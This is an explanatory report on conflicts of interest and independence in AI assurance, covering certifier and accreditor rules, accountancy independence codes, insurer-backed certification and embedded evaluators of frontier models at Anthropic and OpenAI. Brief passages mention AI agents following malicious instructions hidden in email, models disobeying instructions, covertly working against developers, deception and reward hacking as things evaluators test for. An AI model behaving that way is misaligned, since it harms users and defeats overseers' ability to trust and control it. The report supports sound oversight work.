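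ACCREDIA's table also covers payments to consultants who bring in clients. If the consultant advised the client, the payment creates a relationship with the certifier, which would normally have to wait two years before certifying the client. In October 2010 IAF's members agreed on an alternative, which ACCREDIA accepts. The certifier must tell the client and its own staff about the commission and keep the documents available for the accreditor. It must also assess the risks of that particular relationship, have its impartiality committee review how it manages them, and scrutinise these audits and certification decisions more closely. It may need to send observers to additional audits. So the commission in the Larkfield case need not prevent certification, but Larkfield would have to tell the X-ray company about it.

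ACCREDIA has relaxed its supervision over time. ACCREDIA (2016) required certifiers to report these commissions at least twice a year and barred them from sharing premises with management-system consultants. Since June 2020, certifiers have only had to keep lists of them ready for assessors' visits. They may also share premises with a consultancy if the two have no clients in common, or if the consultancy keeps only support staff there, such as secretaries. Both versions of the table apply the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the change came from ACCREDIA's judgement, not a new rule.

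ACCREDIA's entry on penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's computer systems, is the closest it comes to covering the testing of AI models. ACCREDIA lets a certifier do these tests if they identify gaps without proposing specific solutions and the certifier includes them in its risk analysis. By analogy, it might let a certifier attack a client's model and report the weaknesses, though it wrote this entry before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

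ACCREDIA also accepts a certifier that works mainly for one client, provided the certifier addresses the risk. It puts such certifiers under closer surveillance and checks their accounts, but sets no limit on the share of income that can come from one client. A certifier that earned most of its income from one AI developer could therefore be accredited.

### Accreditation reaches AI

Accreditors had to learn about AI before they could judge AI certifiers. Canada's accreditor, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), started a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes two parallel tracks. Participants assessed an organisation's AI management system against the draft standard on one track and reviewed individual AI products under the rules for product certifiers on the other. SCC then tightened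 its expectations for evidence and clarified what auditors needed to know.

The pilot also showed how general ISO/IEC 42001 is. SCC concluded that in higher-risk settings certifiers should combine it with a sector scheme that has testable criteria and rules for sampling, as they do in forestry and food safety. This would also make impartiality easier to supervise, because an assessor who watches an audit against a vague requirement can't easily tell leniency from a reasonable difference of opinion.

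UKAS moved more slowly. By July 2024, six certifiers had applied to join its pilot, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), but UKAS was still defining the competence its own assessors would need and hoped to begin assessments that autumn. BSI announced its UKAS accreditation in November 2025.

At least six accreditors now offer accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001: SCC, UKAS, ANAB, NABCB, ACCREDIA and the Dutch RvA. They didn't adopt ISO/IEC 42006 on a common date. SCC started with the draft and has held all new applicants to the final text since its publication. ANAB lists the 2025 edition and a rule of its own among its requirements but gives no transition date. NABCB had added the new clauses to its form by April 2026.

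There doesn't seem to be a worldwide deadline for the change. IAF issued transition requirements for several revised standards, including the one for certifiers of information security, but ISO/IEC 42006 had no earlier edition for certifiers to move from. The lack of a deadline mostly affects early certificates. ANAB had run its programme for about 18 months before the final AI rules came out, so it could not have assessed its first applicants against them.

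### Certificates from outside the system

In most markets a firm can legally issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. It could write a company's AI policies and certify them the same week, and no accreditor would have any power over it. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first AI certifier that SCC accredited, warned in Sartoretto's article about cheap offers from unaccredited firms, and BSI has raised the prospect of a "wild west" of such providers. Both companies compete with these firms, but they are right that nobody independent has checked the firms' competence and impartiality.

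An accredited certifier can also issue unaccredited certificates in fields outside the scope of its accreditation. In 2019 a European Accreditation committee considered a certifier that was accredited for quality and environmental management and sold both unaccredited certificates and consultancy for workplace safety. The committee did not object to the certificates, but it ruled out the consultancy because the ban covers all management systems, whether or not the certifier is accredited for them.

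Buyers therefore have to check what an accreditation covers, as well as whether it exists. IAS has accredited Thoropass Certification only for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile of the wider business, lists ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, among those the business supports. If the certifier issued an AI certificate, the IAS accreditation would not cover it.

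The ban may lead some firms to give up accreditation, because unaccredited firms can sell advice and certificates together. Such a firm would lose customers whose buyers insist on an accredited certificate, but it could keep those whose buyers accept an unaccredited one.

Certifiers also pay their accreditors, which creates a self-interest threat at the accreditor's level. They can sometimes choose their accreditor, so a strict one could lose business to a more lenient one. ANAB and IAS both accredit certifiers in the United States, and BSI holds AI accreditations from three countries. An accreditor with many certifiers depends less on any one of them than a small certifier depends on its main client, but it may still hesitate to offend a large one. It is hard to tell whether fees have ever softened a decision, because accreditors publish little about what they find.

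### Software vendors and their auditors

Some makers of compliance software also provide the audits. Thoropass, for example, sells its software together with audits by its own firm, and assigns the auditor on the customer's first day. As in the Larkfield case, whether clause 5.2.5 allows this depends on whether the software business gives advice and how the group is organised. IAS presumably decided that the arrangement was allowed before it accredited Thoropass Certification, but the accreditation certificate doesn't include its reasons.

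A vendor and an auditor can be just as close even when they have separate owners. If a certifier gets much of its revenue from customers of one consultancy, ACCREDIA wants the certifier's impartiality committee to approve the arrangement. But it also says "it's too easy to avoid controls", because its assessors rely on what clients write in their applications about the consultants they used. A client that doesn't think of its software vendor as a consultant may not mention it.

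In March 2026 a dispute over the start-up Delve drew attention to these ties. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver accused the company of drafting auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and relying on audit firms that approved them without genuine checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarised the accusation as fabricating evidence for ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which accountants give an opinion on a company's security controls. Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, denied it. In a video on 3 April they spoke of a smear campaign, and Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, also reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

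Little more than that had been established by early April. Y Combinator's decision doesn't prove the allegations, and whether any auditor had signed a sham report was still in dispute.

If a vendor did write an auditor's conclusions, an accredited certifier that accepted them would breach its duty to keep authority over its own decisions, whether or not the two firms shared an owner or paid each other commissions. An accreditor could struggle to notice, because the files would look complete. Its assessors would have to compare reports on different clients and spot the repeated wording, or ask the auditor how it did a particular test. They wouldn't look at the SOC 2 reports, since those fall under the accountants' own rules.

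### How often accreditors punish certifiers

Published sanctions are rare and mostly unexplained. According to UKAS's *Sanctions*, UKAS suspended the entire accreditation of 36 organisations in the year to June 2026 and withdrew that of 25, some of which may be among the 36. Most were laboratories and medical services, but four of the suspensions and two of the withdrawals concerned certification bodies. From January 2020 to June 2026, UKAS suspended certification bodies eight times and withdrew their accreditation nine times. It doesn't give reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many of these cases involved impartiality.

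ANAB does give brief reasons for suspensions and withdrawals. Its list includes eight suspensions of management-system certifiers, dated from 2022 to 2025. Six were voluntary, one was financial and one resulted from the war in Ukraine. Nearly all the withdrawals ANAB recorded between January 2020 and July 2026 were also voluntary, many of them after one certifier had bought another. Only one entry mentions a failure to meet requirements, and none mentions impartiality. The voluntary cases may include certifiers that left before ANAB could act against them.

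The low numbers could mean that certifiers obey the ban, or that accreditors settle most breaches through corrections before they reach a sanction. ACCREDIA's doubts about its own checks suggest that some breaches also go unnoticed. A case in Dubai shows that an accreditor can miss even a gross failure. Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance* reports that two undercover journalists, posing as directors of a non-existent electrical firm, bought a quality-management certificate from an accredited certifier. Dubai's accreditor investigated after they published the story in February and withdrew the certifier's accreditation in May, which left nearly 1,500 other certificates from that certifier in doubt.

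## The case for the accountancy model

The accountants who sign SOC 2 reports work under more permissive rules than certifiers do. An accountancy firm can run a large consulting business and still give independent opinions, provided it doesn't advise and assess the same client on the same subject. Supporters of this model think it suits AI because few people understand the technology well enough to advise on it or assess it.

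Supporters of the accountancy model argue that a licensed profession has strengths, such as scale, that a new trade of AI auditors lacks. KPMG's network has more than 276,000 people in 138 countries and territories. A firm of that size can put a security tester, a medical-device specialist and an experienced auditor on one team without hiring freelancers. It can also use what its consultants learn at one bank to improve its assessment of another, as long as it keeps its clients' secrets.

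An accountancy firm also has a lot to lose. A client can sue it over a careless opinion, and in some circumstances so can outsiders who relied on the opinion. A scandal in its AI work could drive away audit and tax clients too.

Accountants also check one another's work. On many engagements, a second partner reviews the main judgements before the firm signs. In the peer review programme of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, another firm examines a sample of finished work about every three years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. According to the Journal of Accountancy, its inspections in 2025 found significantly fewer cases of auditors lacking enough evidence for their opinions than its inspections in 2024. A state board can take away the licence of an accountant who breaks the rules, but an unlicensed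 AI auditor faces no comparable penalty.

The inspection results concern financial statements, so they are weak evidence of how well accountants would assess AI. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), which announced a joint paper with the AICPA, called accountants "uniquely positioned" to close the trust gap, but both bodies represent accountants. California's exemption for accountants, discussed later, suggests that some legislators share their confidence.

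### Threats and safeguards, step by step

The AICPA's Code of Professional Conduct applies to its members in the United States. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that many other countries adopt or adapt. Both codes set out the same basic method for deciding whether a firm is independent enough to take on an assessment.

Suppose the X-ray software company from the earlier example asks an accountancy firm for an opinion on its claim that its AI controls worked from January to June. The firm's consultants have already commented on a draft of the company's procedure for approving new models.

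The firm first identifies the threats, and the obvious one here is self-review. IESBA's code lists the four threats described earlier and adds advocacy, which arises when a firm promotes its client's interests. The AICPA's code lists seven, including management participation and adverse interest, such as a lawsuit between the firm and its client.

Next the firm evaluates how serious each threat is by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would conclude that the firm's independence was compromised. A few comments from its consultants on spelling and layout would hardly matter. The threat would be much more serious if they had suggested which test results should cause a model to be held back.

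If a threat is too serious, the firm must end the relationship that causes it, apply safeguards or decline the work. A typical safeguard is to keep the consultants off the assessment team and have an accountant with no connection to the client review the team's conclusions. The firm then considers whether the remaining threat is acceptable and records its reasoning. The FRC's *Revised Ethical Standard 2016* (2016), a British standard since replaced, follows much the same order: threats and safeguards, a quality review, an overall conclusion and documentation.

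Both codes also prohibit some conduct regardless of safeguards. A firm may not take on management responsibilities for a client it assesses, such as setting its policies or deciding which recommendations to adopt. Under the AICPA's code, the client must appoint someone with suitable skill and knowledge to oversee any advisory work, and must accept responsibility for the results. A start-up with no one who understands AI risk would struggle to meet these requirements honestly.

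The boundary between advising and certifying is less strict than summaries of the accountancy model usually suggest. American accountants commonly sell a client a "readiness assessment", which identifies gaps in its controls, and later examine the same controls for SOC 2. The AICPA's code can allow this if the client makes the decisions. ISO/IEC 42006 also lets a certifier check readiness, but not recommend company-specific solutions.

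The method is flexible enough to cover ties that no rule-writer foresaw. Its weakness is that the firm itself decides what the informed outsider would think, while a fee depends on the answer. Peer reviewers may disagree later, but only if they happen to choose that engagement to review.

### Looser rules outside the financial audit

Most of the AICPA's detailed guidance on independence concerns financial statements, but Mullins explains in *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements* that it applies to every attestation. PEEC is the AICPA's ethics committee, and SSAEs are its attestation standards, which cover SOC 2 examinations and opinions on AI controls. The committee has begun to clarify how the guidance works for these engagements. Its first changes took effect on 15 June 2026 and didn't alter what the code was intended to require. Journal of Accountancy's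 *PEEC exposure draft seeks to clarify requirements for SSAE engagements* describes them as the first of five phases.

The main difference is in how the rules treat a firm's other work for the same client. A wide range of such work can compromise the firm's independence when it audits the client's accounts, but when it attests to something else, the AICPA's code generally allows services unrelated to the specific subject. A firm that had valued a developer's shares might be unable to audit its accounts but could still give an opinion on its AI controls. This makes sense for self-review, since the valuation has nothing to do with the controls. It does less about self-interest, because a firm with a lucrative valuation contract may not want to upset the client over its AI controls.

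The AICPA's code also has no equivalent to the certifiers' two-year wait. It requires a firm to be independent during the engagement and the period its report covers. In the first phase, the committee replaced "period covered by the financial statements" with "period covered by the attest report". *Professional Standards Spotlight* (2026), from NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, notes that this period can vary by type of engagement. An opinion on controls might cover six months, while an opinion on a system as it stood on one date covers a single day. A firm that advised in March and reported on the system as it stood on a day in June would still have to evaluate the self-review threat, but no fixed rule would make it wait until the client had replaced its work.

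IESBA's code also treats financial audits more strictly than most other assurance work. For listed companies and other "public interest entities", it forbids the auditor to provide any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit, even with safeguards. If such a client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must arrange an extra review, and after five years it must normally resign. The rules for most other assurance work set no such figure and leave more to the firm's judgement.

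In January 2025 IESBA issued ethics standards for certain sustainability assurance that are as demanding as its audit rules and cover assessors who aren't accountants. IESBA could do the same for AI assurance, but that would remove some of the flexibility that attracts firms to this market.

The AICPA recently considered IESBA's more restrictive rules on complex tax advice but chose to keep a principles-based approach, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC finalizes revisions to tax services independence guidance*. The AICPA's *Tax Services Ethics Interpretation* (2026) instead gives members guidance on evaluating advocacy and self-review threats.

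Some AI reports offer much less than an opinion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant performs tests that the client has chosen and reports the results. Sensiba, a firm that sells such reports, says on its page *AI Accuracy* that the client can "define exactly what aspects of their AI they want tested". Even a completely independent accountant might correctly report a high accuracy rate on 500 routine cases and leave out the difficult ones, and the report would then tell a buyer very little.

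### What Sarbanes-Oxley forbids

The US Congress decided that professional judgement wasn't enough when auditing the accounts of listed companies. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also sold it consulting services.

Section 201 bars a firm from selling certain services to a listed company while it audits that company:

- bookkeeping
- designing or implementing financial information systems
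- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- internal audit outsourcing
- management functions and human resources
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB can ban additional services. Most remaining services, including tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee, which consists of independent directors. An audit firm may sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit.

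Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for the firm within the year before the new audit began. Certifiers have no such rule. A version for AI would need a different list of jobs, because the person who decides whether a model is safe to release matters more here than the controller.

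The AICPA's code has similar rules for attestation. *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association* (2025), from Wisconsin's accountancy institute, WICPA, reports a ban on working for a client while in a position to influence its assessment. The ban took effect in September 2026 and comes with a duty to report when one intends to accept a client's job offer.

| Situation | Certifiers (ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006) | AICPA code, attestation on AI | Sarbanes-Oxley, audits of listed companies |
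|---|---|---|---|
| Advising companies the firm doesn't assess | Forbidden for management systems | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advising the client on an unrelated subject | Forbidden if it concerns a management system | Generally allowed | Listed services forbidden; most others need approval |
| Advising the client on the subject assessed | Forbidden | Possible if the client makes the decisions and the threat is acceptable | Listed services forbidden |
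| Waiting period after advice | Two years for related bodies and individuals | No fixed wait | No fixed wait |

Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require those who test a company's AI to be independent of it. A company's financial auditor could also attest to its AI controls if the audit committee approved. EY, for example, has long audited Alphabet and Meta. It knows both companies well, which would save time, but a second contract with either would give it more income to protect. The Act also bans auditors from designing financial systems for the companies they audit, but it wouldn't automatically stop them from advising on a customer-service chatbot.

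### A separate audit practice within the firm

Britain has tried to change the incentives of people inside audit firms. In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, asked Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC to separate their audit practices from their other businesses by June 2024. Each practice has its own financial results and its own governing board with a majority of independent members. Audit partners' pay should reflect the audit practice's contribution to profits, and the rest of the firm shouldn't persistently subsidise the audit practice.

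Separating the financial results of audit and consulting addresses a weakness in the threats-and-safeguards method. Keeping a consultant off an audit doesn't help much if the audit partner's bonus depends on consulting sales. With separate results, the partner has less to gain from pleasing a client that might hire the consultants.

But the businesses still share a name and owners, and a scandal in one would hurt the other. The separation was also designed for financial audits, so a firm that sells AI assurance from its advisory business would need similar arrangements within that business to give its AI assessors the same protection.

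### The firms move into AI

The largest accountancy firms have already started selling AI assurance. PwC introduced "Assurance for AI" to give boards, regulators and customers confidence that a company's systems are effective and fair. EY has been updating its SOC reports and developing attestation that covers AI systems from development to retirement, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. Bramwell's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* describes a service that checks that agents work, monitors their behaviour and helps companies keep them within set limits.

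Here the word "assurance" covers different jobs. Helping a company keep its agents within limits sounds like operating a control, and a firm would have trouble giving an independent opinion on a control it helped operate. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* lists AI risk assessments and model validation among the services that firms sell. Either could be advice for managers or evidence for outsiders. A buyer has to find out whether the firm is giving a formal opinion, and to whom.

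Smaller firms work under several schemes. Sensiba offers SOC 2 examinations, penetration tests and ISO/IEC 42001 certification, for which ANAB accredited it in May 2025. Like Aprio, it has to follow the certifiers' ban on advising clients in its certification business, even though accountancy rules would allow the advice. The same firm may therefore be free to help a client prepare for a SOC 2 examination but barred from helping it prepare for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, even when both examine largely the same AI controls.

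In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint product with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a business that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The product was still being piloted that autumn, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

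Each half covers something the other lacks. The SOC 2 examination covers a company's general controls but not the particular ways an agent can fail, such as by following malicious instructions hidden in an email. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter. The retesting is an improvement because an annual report on an agent could be out of date within weeks if the company replaced the underlying model. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until mid-January 2027.

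The partnership gives the AICPA its own conflict of interest. The AICPA writes the independence rules for American accountants and now has a stake in a product they will sell. A strict reading of those rules could reduce the number of firms able to offer the product.

### An insurer that writes the standard

AIUC provides "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents", according to Schellman, an American accountancy firm that audits against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. AIUC also accredits the auditors who use the standard. In ISO certification, separate organisations write the standard, issue the certificates, and accredit the certifiers.

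The insurance business could make AIUC more careful. An ordinary certifier collects its fee whether or not the client's agent later causes damage. An insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to make its tests demanding. Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent. It began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s with the support of American fire insurers, who wanted fewer fires.

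The strength and scope of this incentive depend on the policies. If AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers and keeps a commission, it loses little when an agent fails. Policies also have limits and exclusions. An insurer would have reason to test whether an agent wrongly promises refunds, because customers can claim the money, but less reason to test for harm to people who can't sue or for a disaster far larger than the policy limit. That makes insurance a better check on business software than on a frontier model's most dangerous capabilities.

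AIUC also has a motive to be lenient. If a certificate helps a company buy a policy, AIUC could lose both a certification customer and an insurance customer by refusing to certify the company. A client may also be less frank with an assessor who works closely with its insurer, because a weakness admitted during an audit could raise its premium or give the insurer grounds to dispute a claim. Publishing who bears the losses, and having someone other than AIUC supervise the auditors, would largely address these problems.

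AIUC's commercial ties already overlap. KPMG's US firm, a possible provider of such audits, has obtained AIUC-1 certification for an AI capability. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its agents had earned the certificate and that its platform supported AIUC-1 audits. An auditor who relied on that platform would find it awkward to fail Fieldguide. Such overlaps are common in a small market, but buyers should be able to see them.

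### Independence in the White House accord

Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, pointed out in Fortune on 6 November 2026 that the White House accord of September doesn't define who qualifies as an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

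In Desai's example, a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, and the firm agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. If the firm helped design those controls, its objectivity "deserves scrutiny". Even if it had no part in the design, customers may read a limited finding as approval of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation "where appropriate". An assessor must also be able to report a serious vulnerability when the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope.

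Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain customers if the government adopted these standards. Desai also praises the AICPA and AIUC product, and Schellman audits against AIUC-1. The gap in the accord is still real, but the remedy calls for some caution, since rules based on existing professional standards would favour firms that already meet them. Desai partly addresses this by saying that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and that costs must not exclude smaller developers.

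Desai's remedy is also milder than the certifiers' ban. Scrutiny of a firm that designed the controls might lead only to a safeguard and a paragraph of disclosure. To settle the matter, the accord would have to specify whether such a firm may do the assessment at all.

### When an insight becomes advice

Financial auditors now use AI in their work, which makes it harder to separate auditing from advice. An auditor who once sampled invoices can now have software read all of them. The software may reveal that a supplier overcharges or that one warehouse loses more stock than the others, which managers would want to know.

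Accounting Today's *New technology means new ethical dilemmas for accountants* reports that clients increasingly ask for such findings to help them make decisions, which turns the work into advice. A regulator quoted in the article warned of "scope creep", in which a firm gives a little more detail each year until it has taken on management responsibility without noticing.

On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on the problem, *Ethics and Technology*, after auditors asked for help. According to Wraight's *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (2026), the guidance explains existing requirements and adds none. It covers auditors who pass insights to a company's managers or board, and auditors who give the managers or board access to the technology to produce insights themselves.

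Whether sharing an insight threatens an auditor's independence depends on where the insight came from. If an auditing standard requires the auditor to report something, such as a weakness in financial controls, telling the board isn't a separate service and poses no threat to independence. Insights from work done to support the audit opinion may often need no formal review either. The risk is greater when the auditor did the work for some other reason, as Umesh (2026) also reports in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*.

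The guidance discusses four threats to auditors' independence: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity. An auditor whose insights start to steer the company's decisions may in effect be helping to run it. One who regularly offers ideas on subjects unrelated to the audit may look too close to management. If the insight comes from technology that the client lacks, outsiders may suspect that the auditor is showing it off as a "basis for winning future work". In *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, Hodge (2026) summarised the guidance as a warning not to overhype AI to sell more services.

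The FRC anticipated part of this. Its letter to IESBA, *Proposed Technology-related Revisions To The Code* (2022), supported new international provisions on licensing technology to clients. Auditors still needed help four years later, which suggests that general principles leave many everyday cases unsettled. They let an auditor mention a useful finding without first consulting a lawyer, but two honest firms could disagree about what they allow.

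The guidance concerns financial audits, but a firm that assesses AI could face a harder version of the same problem. It might test a client's agent with its own software and then license that software to the client, who runs the tests every week and adjusts the agent until it passes. Even if the firm's consultants gave no advice, its next assessment would examine an agent tuned to its own tests. A good result might then show only that the client had used the software well.

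## The case for disclosure and working conditions

In certification and accounting, another firm can usually replace one that has a conflict of interest. This is less certain for frontier models, because few people know how to test them and many of those who do have worked for or alongside a developer. Specialist evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, therefore expect some ties to developers to remain. They would trust an evaluation if the evaluator controls its methods and the published text, has enough information to reach a sound conclusion, and discloses its ties to the developer.

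### Why a ban might do more harm than good

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier model developers, acknowledged that few outside organisations could assess these models rigorously and securely. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, requires knowing both how language models behave when tested and which laboratory steps an amateur would fail at. If the certifiers' two-year wait applied to everyone who had advised a developer, the remaining assessors might have no ties to it but not know what to look for.

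An assessor without ties can also miss a great deal for lack of access. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. If a developer lets its own AI agents change code on its servers, an outside tester can find out whether the model sometimes disobeys instructions, but not whether anyone at the company reads the alerts when it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance for audits, similarly says that even the best third-party assessments made too little use of non-public information.

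Putting evaluators inside the company gives them better access but, as Chiodo and Edwards warned, increases the familiarity threat. The specialists accept that risk to get better evidence, and they rely on disclosure to limit it.

One weakness of disclosure is that, unlike a ban, it leaves the hardest judgement to the reader. Someone who learns that an evaluator used to work for the developer can't easily tell whether to discount the report slightly or disregard it.

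### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

Several of these organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve groups that Transluce founded and chairs. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published a standard and checklist, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), on 4 December 2025.

Section 2.2 sets the condition that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." A developer that owned its evaluator would presumably fail this condition. The condition covers only the developer under evaluation, so it does not address control by that developer's competitors.

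Section 2.4 covers whether the evaluator has "clearly disclosed" conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Under it, point 3 covers equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and point 5 covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. The evaluator answers these questions in a checklist that it can publish with its report. Readers can then compare evaluators on the same points, though they rely on each evaluator's own answers.

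The AI Evaluator Forum set out its position on payment, access and editorial control in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. They named five conditions that they considered the minimum, and cited AEF-1 as an example of how to standardise such conditions.

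The evaluator must be meaningfully independent. No frontier developer should own or govern it, or do other significant business with it. It may charge an ordinary fee, as a certifier does, but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. It must have full editorial control, and must disclose and mitigate its conflicts of interest.

The signatories also want each developer to bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. This partly makes up for the weakness of disclosure, because a reader who can't judge one evaluator's ties can still see that another reached a different conclusion.

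They want evaluators to publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under. A developer could request redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the developer's board without going through its managers.

A developer shouldn't punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and such a conclusion shouldn't put the evaluator's funding at risk. Evaluators should also have the same access as the developer's senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

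Clause 5.2 of the certifiers' standard mainly lists what the assessor must refuse. The Forum's conditions place most of the duties on the developer, which seems right when a handful of companies decide who gets access. But developers must first agree to these conditions, and the Forum can't force them to.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of an evaluation can vary within a few months. On 1 September METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, done under an unpaid agreement. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days of access to the model to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

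In October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluators know about it while they write.

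Anthropic later offered evaluators better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the team had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and it named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The Forum's letter would exclude a large consultancy such as Accenture if it had other significant business with a frontier developer.

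The METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team drew on performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and about 15 interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

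METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing its redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

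Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but can't check the reasoning. This is a serious limit because METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, so another competent team with the same documents might have reached a different figure. When readers have to rely this much on an evaluator's judgement, its ties to the developer matter more than if the data were public.

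METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a view that an evaluator anxious to please would probably have left out.

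According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment but received free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models, and used most of them for data analysis. METR has no fee to lose under this arrangement, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work.

Few members of the public will read these disclosures. An Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". That description is fair but incomplete, since it would have applied equally well to METR in September, when Anthropic could edit METR's text.

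### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs.

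Transluce published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

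Transluce controls its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. The second restriction could hide the kind of finding that justifies embedding evaluators, since outsiders can test released models without being embedded. As a partial remedy, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, and it will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions.

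| Condition | Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, but free tokens | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Equal to that of senior internal risk assessors | "Employee-like", though not unrestricted | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
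| Redaction | Time-limited and for listed purposes | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on unreleased models |
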